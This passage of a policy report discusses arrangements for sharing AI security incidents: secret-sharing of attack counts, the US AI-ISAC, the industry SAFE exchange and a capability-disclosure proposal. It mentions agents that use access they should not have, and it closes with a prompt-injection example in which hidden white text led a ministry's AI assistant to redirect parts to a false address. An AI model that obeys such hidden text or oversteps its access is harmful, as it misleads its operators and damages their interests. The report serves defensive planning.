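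When B receives 802 from A, it learns nothing about A's count. A picked 802 at random, so B would have been just as likely to receive it if A had recorded 500 attacks. The same is true of the 793 that C receives.

Countries can still learn something about each other's counts from the total. B can subtract its own 30 from 49 and learn that A and C recorded 19 between them. If B and C share their counts, they can work out that A recorded 12. No way of calculating an exact total can prevent this, but a larger group makes it harder, because 19 of 20 countries would have to pool their counts to find the last one's. If the countries plan to publish the total, they can also add random noise to it without a trusted body.

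In 2020, researchers at MIT reported that they had used a related method, encrypted calculation, to combine six large companies' figures on their defences and their losses from cyber attacks without any company showing its own figures to anyone. This shows that competitors can agree to such a calculation, though six volunteers with good security teams are easier to work with than six governments.

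Secret sharing doesn't stop anyone from lying. If C enters 0 instead of 7, the total is 42, and A and B can't tell that it's wrong. A cryptographic proof could show that C's number is between 0 and 200 without revealing it. That would catch a false 700, but not a false 0. In one respect, secret sharing makes lying harder to discover, since nobody else can see C's claimed count and compare it with C's circumstances.

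Numbers reported honestly can also mislead, because members may detect different shares of the attacks on them or define an attack differently. Members could let inspectors compare a randomly chosen member's logs with its entry, but few would allow this for military systems. The calculation is therefore most useful to countries that already trust each other to answer truthfully and fear only exposure.

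### The American AI sharing centre

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Companies in an industry, such as banking or energy, use ISACs to exchange information about threats. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology rather than an industry. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre.

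In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the government was still considering several options and had no launch date. He called the plan a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). That appears to be the latest official account of its progress.

Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating existing groups. IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for information technology companies, agrees in a commentary titled *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. An existing centre obviously stands to benefit from this approach, but it also already has members and procedures. A new centre would make more sense if AI developers wouldn't join the old ones.

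The agencies that are supposed to build the AI-ISAC have their own problems. The standards centre has no permanent director, and its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussion of the president's AI task force. It is also unclear who would lead. AI isn't one of the 16 sectors the US government treats as critical infrastructure. A report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making it one, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity, but a former homeland security official predicted a "turf war" over the role (Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

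Officials haven't publicly offered other governments a place in the centre, and the action plan describes its purpose as sharing information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Foreign membership would also create a legal difficulty, because the 2015 act doesn't protect American companies that share indicators with foreign powers. A separate feed for allies, controlled by the US government, would be more realistic, though it would still depend on officials passing the information on.

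### SAFE

The industry has since proposed its own arrangement, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft on 4 August 2026. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat helped write it, and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software projects, asked for public comments. The procedures were not yet final, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026).

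Under the draft SAFE proposal, organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI. SAFE would notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across organisations, and publish advice. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that SAFE could also publish reusable tests and detection rules, and that no single vendor should be able to control its findings.

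Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who had doubts about Gold Eagle, thinks SAFE is necessary. He said that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no vulnerability to catalogue or patch. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. The TWA crash supports his view, since knowing about United's earlier near miss could have warned TWA of the danger.

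The Linux Foundation cites ASRS as an example, according to the German article *SAFE Working Group*. ASRS works because it combines confidentiality with waived penalties. SAFE can promise confidentiality, as NASA does, but no regulator has promised to waive penalties for companies that report. The draft leaves existing legal duties in place, so a company that reported to SAFE could presumably still face a subpoena from a state attorney general. Congress or the regulators would have to provide the protection from penalties.

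Published descriptions of the draft neither invite nor exclude foreign governments. Any government can read the advice SAFE publishes and could probably comment on the draft, but it is less clear whether one could see the confidential reports. Companies might share less if governments took part, especially governments that can fine them. A foreign response team with no regulatory powers would be easier to admit than a ministry.

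### The 2024 disclosure proposal

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes an arrangement for warnings about what AI models can do, such as help someone design a pathogen or find vulnerabilities automatically. Someone might report that a new model can break into the control software of power stations, even if nobody has attacked the model or used it in an attack.

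The procedure borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A developer or outside researcher who discovers a dangerous capability tells a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator passes important reports to agencies and companies that can prepare for the danger before the public hears about it. In one of the proposal's examples, a developer finds that an unreleased model is good at hacking, so the government and AI companies use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

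O'Brien and colleagues recommended that Congress appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting duties, and that the government name an agency to lead the response to each type of risk. They thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague and could lead companies to report too much out of caution, or too little for fear of falling outside legal protections. They relied partly on a definition and a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

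The US government has since adopted some similar measures, though not the whole design. Gold Eagle coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities that people find with AI. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), Trump's June 2026 order also called for a system through which companies would submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners".

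O'Brien and colleagues designed their procedure for American agencies, AI developers and other private companies. Foreign governments aren't among the intended members, though an American agency could presumably warn them. A warning could matter a great deal, because a model that can attack an American power station can probably attack the same equipment in another country.

### How experts ranked information sharing

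*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranked information and incident sharing second among its priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It was written mostly by people from the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND.

They began with five interviews, having invited 30 people, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then added to the list at a workshop and rated how important each project was. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Another seven experts estimated how much effort the projects would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. The cost-effectiveness score was

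importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

A project therefore scored badly if it was difficult or if many people were already working on it.

"Information and incident sharing" combines three projects that the experts rated separately. The one that came second for importance was for the government to give AI companies intelligence about threats to them. Better organisations for sharing information, such as an AI-ISAC, came seventh. The high cost-effectiveness rank came from the third project, which was to recommend procedures for sharing incidents. It scored 0.59, while the organisations scored 0.08. None of the three was specifically about governments warning each other.

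The importance ranking was also close. The experts gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Intelligence for AI companies scored 46.75, just behind a national deterrence strategy at 46.89. If all 14 experts rated it, changing a single 5 to a 4 would have lowered its score by about 6.4 points (90/14) and moved it to fifth place.

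Irregular sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and the paper acknowledges that some of its recommendations could bring the company business. That matters more for the recommendations on testing and auditing than for those on sharing. The ranking is reasonable evidence that a small group of specialists thought sharing important, but it doesn't show that any particular arrangement works. Gekker and colleagues call ISACs "proven effective" in finance, energy and healthcare without giving figures. They mention contribution rules only as something a future centre could adopt.

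### Three versions of one report

The defence ministry whose AI assistant sent generator parts to a false address could use several of these designs at once. It would write one full report and make shorter versions from it.

| | Close ally | Clearinghouse | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | The ministry, by name | "A government body" | Not stated |
| What happened | Hidden text redirected generator parts | Hidden text changed a delivery | Someone misused an e-mail account |
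| Model | Exact version and settings | Name and version, if enough members use it | Nothing |
| Attack text | Harmless version; the original on request | Harmless version | Nothing |
| Test result | 18 successes in 50 trials | The same | Nothing |
| Traces | File hash and false address | A rule for detecting white text | Server address and times |
| Remedy | Clerk approves changes of address | The same | Nothing |

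The ally should get its version on the day the ministry confirms the attack. The text should go through a channel with originator control and be marked to show whether the ally's model vendor may see it. If the ally uses a different model, it can send back its own test results as its contribution.

The clearinghouse needs the file hash and the false address to check whether another member has seen them, but it shouldn't pass them on to everyone. The address might reveal which country the parts were in, and so might the hash if the attacker sent a slightly different file to each ministry. The clearinghouse can do the matching itself and put two victims in touch if both agree. It can send the advice about approvals to all members immediately, and the harmless text only to those that contribute.

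The ministry would normally share nothing with a rival. But suppose its logs show that someone used the supplier's e-mail account from a rented server in the rival's country. If the ministry suspects the rival's own spies, a message would reveal that it had noticed. If the evidence points to criminals, its response team can ask the rival's team to investigate the server, without mentioning the assistant or whether the parts arrived.
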